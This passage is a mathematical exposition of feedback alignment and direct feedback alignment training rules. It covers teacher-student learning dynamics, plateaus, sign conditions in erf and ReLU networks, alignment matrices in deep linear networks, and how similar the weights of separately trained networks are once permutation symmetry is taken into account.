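With one hidden layer, FA and DFA are the same rule, so the results hold for both. In this setting, the "memorisation" in the title of the 2021 paper means fitting the teacher's function, because the student sees each example only once and so cannot memorise them in the ordinary sense.

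The loss depends on the weights only through their overlaps. For normally distributed inputs, $\lambda_k$ and $\nu_m$ also follow a joint normal distribution, and three tables of numbers determine it:

$$Q_{kl} = \frac{w_k \cdot w_l}{N}, \qquad R_{km} = \frac{w_k \cdot \tilde w_m}{N}, \qquad T_{mn} = \frac{\tilde w_m \cdot \tilde w_n}{N}.$$

$Q$ records the lengths of the student's weight vectors and the angles between them, $R$ records how closely each student unit resembles each teacher unit, and $T$ describes the teacher and never changes. Physicists call such summary quantities order parameters. With two hidden units in each network and $N = 500$, the student has 1,002 weights, but nine changing numbers are enough to track it: three in $Q$, four in $R$ and the two output weights.

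The average loss is then a sum of terms that have exact formulas. For example, the average product of a student unit and a teacher unit is

$$\mathbb E\,[g(\lambda_k)\, g(\nu_m)] = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{R_{km}}{\sqrt{(1 + Q_{kk})(1 + T_{mm})}},$$

where $\mathbb E$ stands for the average over inputs.

### The equations of motion

Let one unit of time be $N$ examples. As $N$ grows, the overlaps and output weights follow three equations:

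$$\begin{aligned}
\dot R_{km} &= -\eta\, b_k\, \mathbb E[g'(\lambda_k)\,\nu_m\, e],\\
\dot Q_{kl} &= -\eta\, b_k\, \mathbb E[g'(\lambda_k)\,\lambda_l\, e] - \eta\, b_l\, \mathbb E[g'(\lambda_l)\,\lambda_k\, e] + \eta^2 b_k b_l\, \mathbb E[g'(\lambda_k)\, g'(\lambda_l)\, e^2],\\
\dot v_k &= -\eta\, \mathbb E[g(\lambda_k)\, e].
\end{aligned}$$

Multiplying the change in $w_k$ by $\tilde w_m$ and averaging gives the first equation. A student unit moves towards or away from a teacher unit according to how the error varies with that teacher unit's input, and $b_k$ sets the speed and sign. The equation for $Q$ is longer because both vectors in the product $w_k \cdot w_l$ change at every step. Each change contributes one term, and the product of the two changes contributes the last. The last term would vanish for infinitely small steps, but it remains here because the squared length of $x$ is close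 to $N$. It represents the noise of learning from one example at a time. For $k = l$ it is never negative, so it tends to lengthen the hidden weight vectors.

The feedback weights do not appear in the equation for $v_k$, since the output weights follow their true gradient. Replacing $b_k$ with $v_k$ in the other two equations gives ordinary gradient descent.

In *Forward Learning with Top-Down Feedback*, Srinivasan, Mignacco and colleagues (2023) derive the equations step by step for a related rule. They trace the method to 1995 work on gradient descent by David Saad and Sara Solla and by Michael Biehl and Holm Schwarze, and credit Goldt and colleagues with making it rigorous in 2019. The equations are deterministic because a single example changes an overlap by an amount of order $1/N$, and the fluctuations average out over the $N$ examples in a unit of time.

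Real networks have a finite number of inputs, but Refinetti and colleagues found that the solution of their equations closely matched simulated training with $N = 500$ inputs. Srinivasan and colleagues found equally good agreement at the same size for their own rule, which replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass in which the error modifies the input. This rule is closely approximated by FA with feedback weights that change along with the hidden layer.

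### Early training: the output weights follow the feedback

The equations are easy to solve for the first moments of training. Let the teacher's hidden weight vectors be at right angles to one another, each with $T_{mm} = 1$, and start all the student's weights at zero. The student then outputs zero, so $e = -y$. Every $\lambda_k$ is zero, where the slope of $g$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, and a standard integral gives $\mathbb E[\nu_m y] = \tilde v_m/\sqrt\pi$. The first equation becomes

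$$\dot R_{km} = \eta\, b_k \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\mathbb E[\nu_m y] = \frac{\sqrt2}{\pi}\,\eta\, b_k\, \tilde v_m .$$

All hidden units initially move along the same line, whose direction is the sum of the teacher's hidden vectors weighted by the teacher's output weights. Unit $k$ moves by an amount proportional to $b_k$, in the opposite direction if $b_k$ is negative. The output weights cannot move yet, because $g(0) = 0$.

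They begin to move once the hidden units respond to the input. For small $\lambda_k$, the third equation gives

$$\dot v_k = \eta\, \mathbb E[g(\lambda_k)\, y] \approx \frac{\sqrt2}{\pi}\,\eta \sum_m \tilde v_m R_{km} = \frac{2}{\pi^2}\,\eta^2\, \lVert \tilde v \rVert^2\, b_k\, t .$$

The output weights therefore grow in proportion to the feedback weights, at a rate that increases with time. If they start at zero, their weight alignment is close to 1 as soon as they have moved. This is the same mechanism as in the two-weight example. The teacher's output weights affect this early growth only through the sum of their squares, so reversing any of their signs would not change it.

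Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the calculation for a student whose hidden weights start at a nonzero length and at right angles to the teacher's. The early rate is divided by $1 + q_0$, where $q_0$ is the starting value of $Q_{kk}$. Longer initial hidden vectors therefore delay alignment without changing the direction of growth.

### The plateau, and how the units specialise

The student cannot fully match the teacher while its units all move along a common line, because each unit eventually has to reproduce a different teacher unit. Refinetti and colleagues analyse the resulting plateau for a student and teacher of equal size, $K = M$, with all the teacher's output weights equal to one. A short calculation gives the lengths at which the hidden units stop growing.

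Let $u$ be the input's component along the sum of the teacher's hidden vectors, scaled to variance 1. A student whose hidden vectors all lie on that line knows nothing about the input except $u$. The best prediction it could make is the average of $y$ over all inputs with the same $u$, which works out as

$$\mathbb E[y \mid u] = K\, g\!\left(\frac{u}{\sqrt{2K-1}}\right).$$

The student can match this function exactly. Each hidden vector needs squared length $Q_{kk} = q = 1/(2K-1)$, the value in Refinetti and colleagues' analysis. If each output weight has the sign of its hidden unit's response to $u$, the absolute values of the output weights need to add up to $K$. The remaining error is then unrelated to what the hidden units compute, and all the averages in the equations of motion vanish except the noise term, which is negligible at small learning rates. The feedback weights multiply averages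 that are zero at this resting point, so they don't affect where it lies.

For $K = 2$ the loss starts at 0.333 and plateaus at 0.012, about 3.5% of its starting value. For larger networks the plateau approaches 4.5% of the starting value. So in this model the loss falls by more than 95% before any student unit specializes to a single teacher unit. "Align first, fit second" fairly describes the order in which the weights find their directions, but the loss also falls substantially in the first phase.

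On the plateau, the output weights can also be exactly parallel to the feedback, because only their total size matters there. For example, with $b = (3, 1)$, output weights of $(1.5, 0.5)$ satisfy the condition and have a weight alignment of 1. The perfect solution requires $(1, 1)$, whose alignment with the same feedback is 0.89. A student that reached the plateau fully aligned would therefore have to lose some alignment to finish fitting the teacher.

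The plateau ends when small differences between the hidden units grow and each unit turns towards a different teacher unit. According to Refinetti and colleagues, each output weight then settles at $+1$ or $-1$, matching the sign of its feedback weight, and the hidden weight vector takes the sign that makes the unit's contribution match the teacher's. This is possible because erf is odd, so flipping the signs of both the output weight and the hidden vector leaves the contribution unchanged.

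In a run with two hidden units in each network, Srinivasan and colleagues saw the loss stay on a plateau until the output weights aligned with the feedback, at around $t = 100$, or 50,000 examples. Their feedback weights were also changing, mostly in size, so the run supports the idea that alignment comes before fitting but doesn't test it for fixed feedback weights. In *Analysis of Feedback Alignment*, Eilers (2021) simulated FA and backpropagation on similar teacher-student tasks, with starting weights chosen to produce long plateaus. FA was at least as efficient and accurate as backpropagation in many of these simulations. The systematic advantage Eilers reports for FA, an earlier escape from plateaus, was in deeper students with more hidden units than their teachers.

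The plateau and the two-phase sequence also occur without random feedback. According to *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), theories of ordinary training from small weights consistently show the hidden vectors first turning quickly towards directions set by the data, then growing slowly to fit it. In that literature, "alignment" means alignment between the hidden weights and the data. FA adds a second kind, between the output weights and random feedback weights that don't depend on the data. Only this second kind can favour one mirror solution over another.

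### Does training find the best-aligned solution?

When all the teacher's output weights are one, the sign rule alone determines the student's output weights. A student with $K = M$ can reach any combination of $+1$ and $-1$, and the combination closest to $b$ is the one with the same signs as $b$. Exchanging hidden units makes no difference because all the output weights have the same size, so training maximises alignment exactly when the signs agree.

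With unequal teacher weights the two claims come apart. Suppose the teacher's output weights are $(1, 2)$ and the feedback is $b = (3, 0.5)$. The student again has eight equivalent solutions, four of which have a positive overlap with the feedback:

| Student's output weights $v$ | Overlap $b \cdot v$ | Weight alignment | Signs that agree with $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 1)$ | 6.5 | 0.96 | both |
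| $(2, -1)$ | 5.5 | 0.81 | first only |
| $(1, 2)$ | 4 | 0.59 | both |
| $(1, -2)$ | 2 | 0.29 | first only |

The other four are the negatives of these. Two solutions satisfy the sign rule, and they differ in which student unit matches which teacher unit. Of these two, $(2, 1)$ has the highest alignment of all the solutions, while $(1, 2)$ ranks third, behind a solution with a wrong sign.

The inferior pairing is also stable. For each hidden unit, the FA update is the gradient descent update multiplied by $b_k/v_k$. When every output weight has the same sign as its feedback weight, these factors are all positive, so with small enough steps each unit's hidden weights move downhill at their own speed and the loss falls. Both $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ lie in regions where this holds, so training that comes close enough to either solution will converge to it. Which solution it reaches must therefore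 be determined earlier in training.

The early growth gives some reason to expect the better pairing. The output weights start out proportional to the feedback, so $v_1$ at first grows six times as fast as $v_2$, which might help the first student unit take on the teacher unit with the larger output weight. But the early formula stops applying long before the units specialise, and on the plateau their individual output weights may drift as long as the total stays right. Simulations are needed to test whether any early advantage lasts, ideally with many initial weights for the same feedback.

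The work closest to this question contains no such test. Refinetti and colleagues calculate the plateau for equal teacher weights, where pairing cannot matter. Srinivasan and colleagues repeat the claim that DFA maximises alignment, but their two-unit example follows a single run. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) extends the method of overlaps to much wider networks and derives the dynamics once each student unit has settled on one teacher unit. It fixes every output weight at one in both the student and the teacher, so it cannot test the claim either. For two-layer erf networks, the theory therefore supports only the weaker claim that FA favours solutions whose output weights have the same signs as the feedback weights.

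Learning can also succeed without maximum alignment. Robertson and Koyejo prove that, for losses whose minimum is zero, the loss decays at least as fast as $e^{-\alpha t}$ if the dot product of the true and approximate gradients always exceeds $\alpha$ times the current loss, for some fixed $\alpha > 0$. This is because, with infinitely small steps, the dot product is the rate at which the loss falls. A moderately aligned solution can meet this condition, so the pressure to reduce the loss gives no reason to expect training to maximize alignment.

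### Why ReLU networks can fail

An erf student can satisfy the sign rule for any feedback because of the sign-flip symmetry, which ReLU lacks. A hidden unit $\max(0, \lambda_k)$ bends the network's output along the boundary where $\lambda_k = 0$, upward if $v_k$ is positive and downward if it is negative. Reversing $w_k$ changes which side of the boundary is active but not the direction of the bend.

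If a ReLU teacher's output weights are all $+1$ and its hidden vectors all point along different lines, its output bends upward along $M$ separate boundaries. The student needs at least one unit with a positive output weight for each boundary. When training starts from weights near zero, the conserved quantity ensures that an output weight can have the opposite sign to its feedback weight only while it is very small. The student can therefore recover the teacher only if at least $M$ of its $K$ feedback weights are positive.

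If each feedback weight is positive or negative with equal probability, the chance of a suitable draw is

$$P = \frac{1}{2^K}\sum_{k=M}^{K}\binom{K}{k}.$$

For a teacher with two hidden units, $P$ is 1/4 when the student also has two, 1/2 when it has three, and 247/256 (about 96%) when it has eight. The preprint of *Align, then memorise* prints the formula with different summation limits, which would make success certain at $K = M$ and so contradict the condition the formula is meant to express. Even with the right limits, $P$ is only an upper bound on the success rate, because a suitable draw makes the perfect solution available but doesn't guarantee that training finds it.

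Extra hidden units help here because they give the student more chances to draw the feedback signs it needs, and units with unsuitable feedback can shrink until they no longer contribute. A teacher with one positive and one negative output weight is easier to match than one with two positive weights, because a two-unit student then needs one feedback weight of each sign, which happens half the time.

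Refinetti and colleagues also point to feedback orthogonal to the teacher's output weights as a cause of failure. In the ReLU example with $K = M$, this follows from the sign condition. If all the teacher's output weights are one, orthogonal feedback weights add up to zero, so at least one must be negative (unless all are zero, in which case the hidden layer never trains). For erf, orthogonal feedback can be harmless. For example, the feedback $(1, -1)$ is orthogonal to the teacher's output weights $(1, 1)$ but parallel to the output weights $(1, -1)$ of an equivalent solution.

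The equations of motion add a qualification about step size. The conserved quantity for unit $k$ is $b_k v_k - \tfrac12 Q_{kk}$ in the present notation. For ReLU, the ordinary terms in its rate of change cancel but the noise term does not:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\Big(b_k v_k - \tfrac12 Q_{kk}\Big) = -\tfrac12\,\eta^2\, b_k^2\; \mathbb E[g'(\lambda_k)^2 e^2].$$

The right side is never positive, so noise from individual examples gradually reduces the margin that keeps $v_k$ on the same side as $b_k$. The effect is slight at a small learning rate, because the drift is proportional to $\eta^2$ and training takes a time of order $1/\eta$. At larger rates, the sign condition usually holds, but not always.

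### When alignment and fitting overlap

The case for two successive phases relies on the plateau calculation, numerical solutions and analysis of the equations near the start of training. Garg and Vempala (2021) argue in *How and When Random Feedback Works* that the phases can occur in sequence in simple cases but are highly interleaved in general. They also show that alignment can decrease during training with FA.

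Their example of falling alignment works even in the two-weight network, whose target is $w_1 w_2 = 1$. Let $b = 1$ and start at $w_1 = -1$, $w_2 = 0$. The hidden weight now opposes the feedback, and the output weight, which follows its true gradient, initially moves in the same wrong direction:

| Stage | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Loss reaches a first low | −0.58 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
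| Output weight most opposed to the feedback | 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Loss at its highest | 0.58 | −0.33 | 0.71 |
| Output weight changes sign | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Solution | 1.52 | 0.66 | 0 |

The student first fits the target with the wrong signs. FA then pulls the hidden weight through zero and undoes that progress. The weights align and the loss falls permanently only after that. The order of the phases therefore depends on starting with weights close to zero, as Refinetti and colleagues do in their calculation, but the run still ends at an aligned solution.

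Networks with several outputs present a different difficulty. Garg and Vempala study a linear network with $n$ inputs, $r$ hidden units and $m$ outputs, and inputs that vary equally in all directions. The task is to find hidden weights $Z$ and output weights $W$ whose product equals a given matrix $Y$. With the feedback weights in a matrix $C$, FA follows

$$\dot Z = (Y - ZW)\,C^\top, \qquad \dot W = Z^\top (Y - ZW).$$

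To make alignment easier to analyse, they introduce a variant, FA*, which changes only how the output weights $W$ are set. At every moment, FA* sets $W = (Z^\top Z)^{-1} Z^\top Y$, the best choice for the current hidden layer $Z$, so $W$ no longer lags behind $Z$.

With a single output, $W$ and $C$ reduce to lists $w$ and $c$, with one entry per hidden unit, and FA* does have two clean phases. The overlap $c \cdot w$ never decreases, and the squared error $E$ obeys

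$$\dot E = -2\,(c \cdot w)\, E .$$

If the overlap starts negative, the error first grows. Once the overlap is positive, the error shrinks and eventually vanishes. The teacher-student model of Refinetti and colleagues also has a single output, which is the case where the two-phase description is most likely to hold.

With several outputs, "aligned" no longer has a single answer, since the output weights can agree with the feedback in some directions and oppose it in others. Garg and Vempala collect this information in the matrix $A = CW^\top + WC^\top$. They write $R = (Y - ZW)\,C^\top$ for the error as it reaches the hidden layer through the feedback (this $R$ is unrelated to the overlaps above) and $\ell$ for the sum of its squared entries. If the columns of $Z$ start at unit length and at right angles, FA* obeys

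$$\dot \ell = -\operatorname{Tr}(R A R^\top), \qquad \dot A = 2 R^\top R .$$

The second equation implies that alignment in any fixed direction $x$, measured by $x^\top\! A x$, never falls. The first guarantees a shrinking error only if $A$ is nonnegative in every direction in which error remains. The error may still be large in directions that have yet to align, while others are already well fitted. In a simulation with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 99 hidden units, $\ell$ rose and fell repeatedly and some directions of $A$ remained negative throughout, yet $\ell$ converged to zero. Behaviour under FA itself was similarly uneven.

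Their proof that FA* converges shows why these reversals cannot go on forever. Whenever $\ell$ rises, at least one row of $R$ points in a direction where $A$ is negative. The equation for $A$ then increases alignment in that direction and in all directions near it. Each rise thus reduces the misalignment that made it possible, which limits the total amount by which $\ell$ can increase. A similar argument limits the time $\ell$ can spend falling slowly. From any start in which the columns of $Z$ are linearly independent, $\ell$ tends to zero, and the time until it first drops below $\epsilon$ grows at most in proportion to $1/\epsilon$. With random feedback and enough hidden units, a resting point of this kind is also a perfect fit.

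This account of alignment is more local than the one in the 2021 paper. Large errors produce alignment in the directions where they occur, that alignment allows the errors to shrink, and this happens at different times in different directions. The proof covers only FA*. For ordinary FA, Garg and Vempala found that the loss follows a similar course if the output weights start at their best values for the initial hidden layer, and a more similar one if the output weights also learn faster than the hidden weights. If the output weights start at other values, the extra terms in the equation for $A$ can reduce alignment, as the table above illustrates.

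## Deep networks: how alignment forms across layers, and the evidence for selection

In a deep network, the true error signal at a hidden layer depends on every weight matrix above it. DFA replaces these matrices with one fixed random feedback matrix, so its signal can agree with the true one only if their product is close to the feedback matrix. Refinetti and colleagues explain how this can happen in linear networks, which have no activation function and whose weights can be written down after any number of training steps.

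### Weights built from the feedback

Let all the weights start at zero. At step $s$, DFA changes the first layer by $-\eta F_1 e_s x_s^\top$. The matrix $F_1$ is the same at every step, so it factors out of the sum:

$$W_1 = F_1 A_1, \qquad A_1 = -\eta \sum_{s} e_s x_s^\top .$$

The second layer receives $W_1 x_s = F_1 A_1 x_s$ and changes by $-\eta F_2 e_s (F_1 A_1 x_s)^\top$. Now a feedback matrix factors out on each side:

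$$W_2 = F_2 A_2 F_1^\top, \qquad A_2 = -\eta \sum_s e_s (A_1 x_s)^\top = \eta^2 \sum_s \sum_{r<s} (x_r \cdot x_s)\, e_s e_r^\top .$$

The same step works for every layer above, and gives

$$W_l = F_l A_l F_{l-1}^\top \quad (1 < l < L), \qquad W_L = A_L F_{L-1}^\top .$$

The matrices $A_l$ are the alignment matrices. From $A_2$ upward they are square, with one row and one column per output. $A_2$ is a sum of products of past errors, and each pair of errors counts in proportion to the similarity of the two inputs. If two outputs tend to be wrong together on similar inputs, the entry that links them grows. Higher alignment matrices have the same form, except that the input first passes through the ones below:

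$$A_l = -\eta \sum_s e_s \,(A_{l-1} \cdots A_1 x_s)^\top .$$

This last formula assumes that the columns of each feedback matrix are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another ($F_l^\top F_l = I$).

Refinetti and colleagues call this structure weak weight alignment. When DFA starts from zero weights, it holds exactly at every step, whatever the step size. In the theory of ordinary training, "alignment" has another meaning. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) uses it for neighbouring weight matrices whose singular vectors (the directions that a matrix stretches or shrinks) match, a property that gradient flow does not preserve.

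Weak weight alignment severely restricts the weights. In a network with 100 units per layer and ten outputs, a middle layer has 10,000 weights, but once the feedback is fixed, only the 100 entries of $A_l$ can vary. This doesn't guarantee a high cosine between $W_l$ and $F_l F_{l-1}^\top$, however, because $A_l$ might mix the outputs or weight them very unequally.

### From weight alignment to gradient alignment

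At the last hidden layer the true error signal is $W_L^\top e = F_{L-1} A_L^\top e$, and DFA uses $F_{L-1} e$. The two are parallel for every possible error if $A_L$ is a positive multiple of the identity matrix. One layer further down, the true signal is

$$W_{L-1}^\top W_L^\top e = F_{L-2}\, A_{L-1}^\top \big(F_{L-1}^\top F_{L-1}\big) A_L^\top e .$$

With orthonormal columns the bracket disappears. Repeating the argument shows that the true signal at layer $l$ is $F_l\, A_{l+1}^\top \cdots A_L^\top e$, whereas DFA uses $F_l e$. If all the alignment matrices above layer $l$ are positive multiples of the identity, the gradient alignment at layer $l$ is exactly 1. Refinetti and colleagues call this case strong weight alignment. The weights of each middle layer are then proportional to $F_l F_{l-1}^\top$, and those of the last layer to $F_{L-1}^\top$. The columns of ordinary random feedback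 matrices are only roughly orthonormal. In a layer of 100 units, the cosine between two random columns typically has a magnitude of about 0.1.

A network with a single output cannot fail this test. Each alignment matrix above the first is then a single number, which is trivially a multiple of the identity. It is also positive. With infinitely small steps and feedback columns of length 1, the sums above reduce to

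$$A_2 = \tfrac12 \lVert A_1 \rVert^2, \qquad A_3 = \tfrac12 A_2^2, \qquad A_4 = \tfrac12 A_3^2,$$

and so on, which extends the conserved quantity of the two-weight example to any depth.

Strong alignment leaves the layers above the first with little freedom. The middle layer described above has 10,000 weights, but only their overall scale remains adjustable. Refinetti and colleagues describe these layers as sacrificed so that the first layer can learn. A linear network loses no expressive power this way, because the first layer alone can still produce any linear map from inputs to outputs. A nonlinear network's expressive power comes from what its upper layers compute, so it has to give up some alignment to fit difficult data.

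### Unequal and correlated outputs

With several outputs, the data decide how close the alignment matrices come to the identity. Take a linear network with two hidden layers, orthonormal feedback columns and independent inputs of variance 1. Let it learn $y_1 = 2x_1$ and $y_2 = x_2$, so that one target is twice as large as the other. The alignment matrices stay diagonal here, and each output follows its own chain of equations. For a target of size $c$, with $a_1$, $a_2$, $a_3$ for the entries that belong to it and $r = c - a_1 a_2 a_3$ for the remaining shortfall,

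$$\dot a_1 = r, \qquad \dot a_2 = a_1 r, \qquad \dot a_3 = a_1 a_2 r .$$

It follows that $a_2 = a_1^2/2$ and $a_3 = a_1^4/8$. At first $a_1$ grows in proportion to $c$, so $a_2$ grows like $c^2$ and $a_3$ like $c^4$, and the exponent doubles with each further layer. If one target is twice as large as another, that ratio becomes 4 in $A_2$ and 16 in $A_3$.

The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest entry to the smallest. The cosine that measures gradient alignment is at least $2\sqrt{\kappa}/(1+\kappa)$, with equality for the least favourable direction of the error. This lower bound is weaker for the first hidden layer, which depends on the product of $A_2$ and $A_3$, than for the second, which depends on $A_3$ alone.

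| Target sizes | Stage | $\kappa$ of $A_2$ | $\kappa$ of $A_3$ | Lowest gradient alignment, hidden layer 2 | Lowest gradient alignment, hidden layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | first steps | 4 | 16 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 2 to 1 | at the solution | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 10 to 1 | first steps | 100 | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 10 to 1 | at the solution | 1.9 | 3.7 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The imbalance shrinks later because the error on the larger target vanishes first, while the error on the smaller target keeps adding to its own entries. These are worst cases, and early errors lie mostly along the larger target, where agreement is better. But a network can spend a long time with its second output nearly untrained.

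Correlated targets cause the same problem. If two targets of equal size have a correlation of 0.6, their sum has twice the standard deviation of their difference, and the calculation in the first two rows applies with the sum and difference in place of $y_1$ and $y_2$. If the correlation is 0.98, the last two rows apply instead.

Refinetti and colleagues likewise find that conditioning worsens in higher layers. They also varied the targets in a two-target regression task, and alignment weakened as the targets became more correlated or more unequal in size. Their main text and appendix give different descriptions of the network and different numbers of examples, so the direction of the effect is more useful than its size.

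The gap between weak and strong alignment also appears in deep convolutional networks trained with FA, where *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment* found small increases in weight alignment that did not produce gradient alignment.

### Rise and fall in nonlinear networks

With activation functions, the feedback matrices no longer factor out cleanly, because the slopes $g'$ differ between units and between examples. Refinetti and colleagues therefore measured both kinds of alignment during training on images. Alignment rose and later fell in each layer, starting with the bottom layer and moving up. The linear equations suggest a reason for this order. If the weights start at zero, the second layer's weights cannot change until the first layer produces some activity, the third layer's cannot change until the second layer does, and so on.

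The fall in alignment fits the argument about lost freedom. The network aligns easily while it learns what the first layer can supply, but to fit the remaining examples, the upper layers must do more than relay the error. Wrong labels make this conflict worse because the network can fit them only by memorizing them. When Refinetti and colleagues mislabeled a larger share of the training images, the networks lost more of their alignment.

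So alignment peaks before the end of training. This doesn't contradict the 2021 claim, which compares solutions of equally low loss with one another, not with earlier points in the run. Confirming that claim requires comparing finished networks rather than plotting alignment over time.

### Do separate runs reach the same weights?

Refinetti and colleagues made this comparison with four-layer networks of 100 units per layer. They trained the networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR10), both reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. They used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights from a few examples at a time, and ran the experiment 10 times. The networks started from different random weights, but those trained with DFA shared one set of feedback matrices.

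The cosine between the weights of each pair of trained networks never exceeded 0.01 under backpropagation, but lay between 0.5 and 1 under DFA. Networks that share feedback therefore reach similar weights from different starting points, which is the main evidence for degeneracy breaking in deep nonlinear networks.

Suppose each network's weights are the sum of a common part, set by the feedback and the data, and a private part that depends on the network's own start, and that the private parts of different networks are unrelated. The cosine between two networks' weights is then the share of their squared length that comes from the common part, which is half at a cosine of 0.5 and all of it at 1. A cosine of 0.5, the lower end of the range, therefore indicates a strong pull towards shared weights, but one well short of a unique solution.

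Some of the private part may be left over from initialization. In a linear network with random initial weights, every update to the first layer lies within the space spanned by the columns of $F_1$. With ten outputs, this space covers ten of the hundred directions, and the weight components outside it keep their initial values. These components lower the cosine even if both networks have learned the same thing.

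The weights of separate backpropagation runs are no more similar than chance would make them. Two lists of 10,000 unrelated random numbers, as many as a 100 by 100 layer contains, have a cosine similarity of about 0.01 in magnitude. This chance-level similarity does not by itself show that the runs found unrelated solutions.

### The permutation objection

Shuffling the hidden units of a trained network leaves its function unchanged. But if the weights of a middle layer average about zero, the cosine between that layer's original and shuffled weights is again around 0.01. The backpropagation networks would therefore show a cosine this small even if they had all found the same solution with its units in a different order.

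With backpropagation, we should expect corresponding hidden units to have different numbers in different runs. The update rule treats all hidden units alike, as the symmetry argument for the tanh network showed, so *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, 2021) assumes that all permutations are equally likely outcomes of SGD. Under DFA, each unit has its own row of feedback weights. If unit 17 has the same row in two runs, it receives similar error signals in both and will tend to learn the same role. Shared feedback would then raise the cosine even if it had no influence on which function the network learns.

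How much of the contrast this explains depends on whether independent backpropagation runs are shuffled copies of one another. Entezari and colleagues conjectured something similar, that in wide enough networks most SGD solutions can be permuted so that no loss barrier remains between them. A loss barrier is the extra loss on the straight line between the weights of two networks. In more than 3,000 trained networks, the barriers between independent runs resembled those between random permutations of a single run. Barriers shrank in very wide networks and grew quickly with depth, so the conjecture is less likely to hold for a four-layer network with only 100 units per layer than for a wider or shallower one.

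Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, searched for the permutations themselves. One of their methods, weight matching, reorders the units of one network to maximise the dot product between its weights and those of the other. Reordering does not change the length of the weight vector, so this also maximises the cosine that Refinetti and colleagues measured. A single layer of 100 units has about $10^{158}$ orders, too many to try them all, so weight matching finds the best order for one layer while holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing improves. After matching, Ainsworth and colleagues found no barrier between fully connected networks trained on MNIST, but a barrier remained between thin convolutional networks trained on CIFAR10. In a theoretical study of two-layer ReLU students, Zhan, Li and Wu, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode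 Connectivity*, found that the barrier left after permutation follows a double descent as width grows, so it need not shrink steadily.

A vanished barrier might suggest that the two networks have become nearly identical. They have not. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, measured the distance between the weights before and after matching. For fully connected networks on MNIST it fell from 81.2 to 64.8, a reduction of a fifth, and that was the largest in their study. One can convert these distances into cosines by assuming that both networks have weight vectors of equal length and a cosine near zero before matching. The cosine afterwards is then

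$$1 - \left(\frac{64.8}{81.2}\right)^2 \approx 0.36 .$$

The same calculation gives 0.33 for images of clothing and about 0.13 for two convolutional networks on CIFAR10.

Ito and colleagues split each weight matrix into its singular vectors and found that weight matching mainly aligns those that amplify their input most strongly. These vectors matter most because the activity entering a layer lies largely along them, so two networks may behave alike while most of their weights still differ. A low barrier alone is weaker evidence. Searching directly for the permutation with the lowest barrier removed most of the barrier between the CIFAR10 networks but left the distance between them practically unchanged.

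DFA's 0.5 to 1 on digits should probably be compared with about 0.36 rather than 0.01. The remaining gap suggests that shared feedback does more than fix the order of the units. But the two figures come from different networks with different training settings, and weight matching may miss the best permutation. Matching also makes unrelated networks look more similar, because it picks the best of very many orders. For 100 random vectors of 196 numbers each, the size of a first layer for 14-by-14 greyscale images, the best pairing already has an average cosine of roughly 0.15.

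### Labelling units without changing the gradient

Other experiments have produced consistent numbering of units while keeping the exact gradient. In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) fixed randomly chosen forward weights at random values and trained the rest by backpropagation. Each unit had a different pattern of fixed weights, and all networks shared the same patterns and values. Independently trained networks could then be averaged with little or no loss barrier, without matching their units first. *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (2024) reports similar results on MNIST with a method that gives every weight its own small fixed offset.

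In these networks, the fixed weights are part of the forward computation, so swapping two units changes the function, and the permuted copies no longer have equal loss. DFA doesn't change the network or its loss, so all the permuted copies remain equally good, and only the training rule favours one of them. DFA therefore breaks degeneracy by definition, even if its only effect turns out to be labelling, in which case it would make no practical difference.

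Still, the comparison weakens the inference that high similarity between runs reflects a preference for solutions with high gradient alignment. Any fixed random numbers attached to the units might produce that similarity if they are large enough, though Lim and colleagues needed fixed weights far larger than ordinary starting weights.

Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, explain why strength matters. They call neurons identifiable when the same units learn the same features in every run, and show that identifiability is a matter of degree. A unit with no connection to one pixel may recover its value from neighbouring pixels, so two units with different connections may still be interchangeable on the actual data. They then differ in how large their weights must be to compute a given feature, and training tends to favour small weights. Something similar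 should hold for feedback. With ten outputs, the feedback rows of 100 units lie in a ten-dimensional space, and two units whose rows are nearly parallel receive nearly the same error signal. Such units could swap roles between runs, which would lower the weight cosine without changing the function.

### Same function or different function?

We can't tell from the linear theory whether feedback selects among different functions or only among different weights that compute the same function. If the inputs vary in every direction, only one linear map fits the data perfectly, so all the zero-loss solutions of a linear network make the same predictions. In that case, feedback can only determine how that map is factored into the layers' weight matrices.

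Comparing the predictions of nonlinear networks avoids the problem of how their units are labelled, because predictions do not depend on the order of the units. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) reports both the cosine between the weights of networks trained in the ordinary way and the fraction of images they classify differently. For DFA, the informative control would be to compare pairs of networks that share their feedback with pairs whose feedback is drawn separately at random, with every network starting from different weights and training to the same loss.

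| Measurement | If feedback only labels the units | If feedback also selects the function |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement on test images, shared against separate feedback | the same for both kinds of pair | lower with shared feedback |
| Weight cosine after matching, shared against separate feedback | about the same | higher with shared feedback |
| Weight cosine after matching, backpropagation against shared feedback | does not decide the question | does not decide the question |

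The last comparison is the obvious one to run because it would show how much of the original contrast comes from how the hidden units are numbered. It can't decide the question alone, since DFA might produce more similar weights than backpropagation whatever the feedback, for instance by confining the updates to fewer directions. The first row is the cleanest test because it needs no matching algorithm. For the second row, the chance level could be measured by also matching untrained networks, and matching tanh networks would require sign flips as well as permutations.

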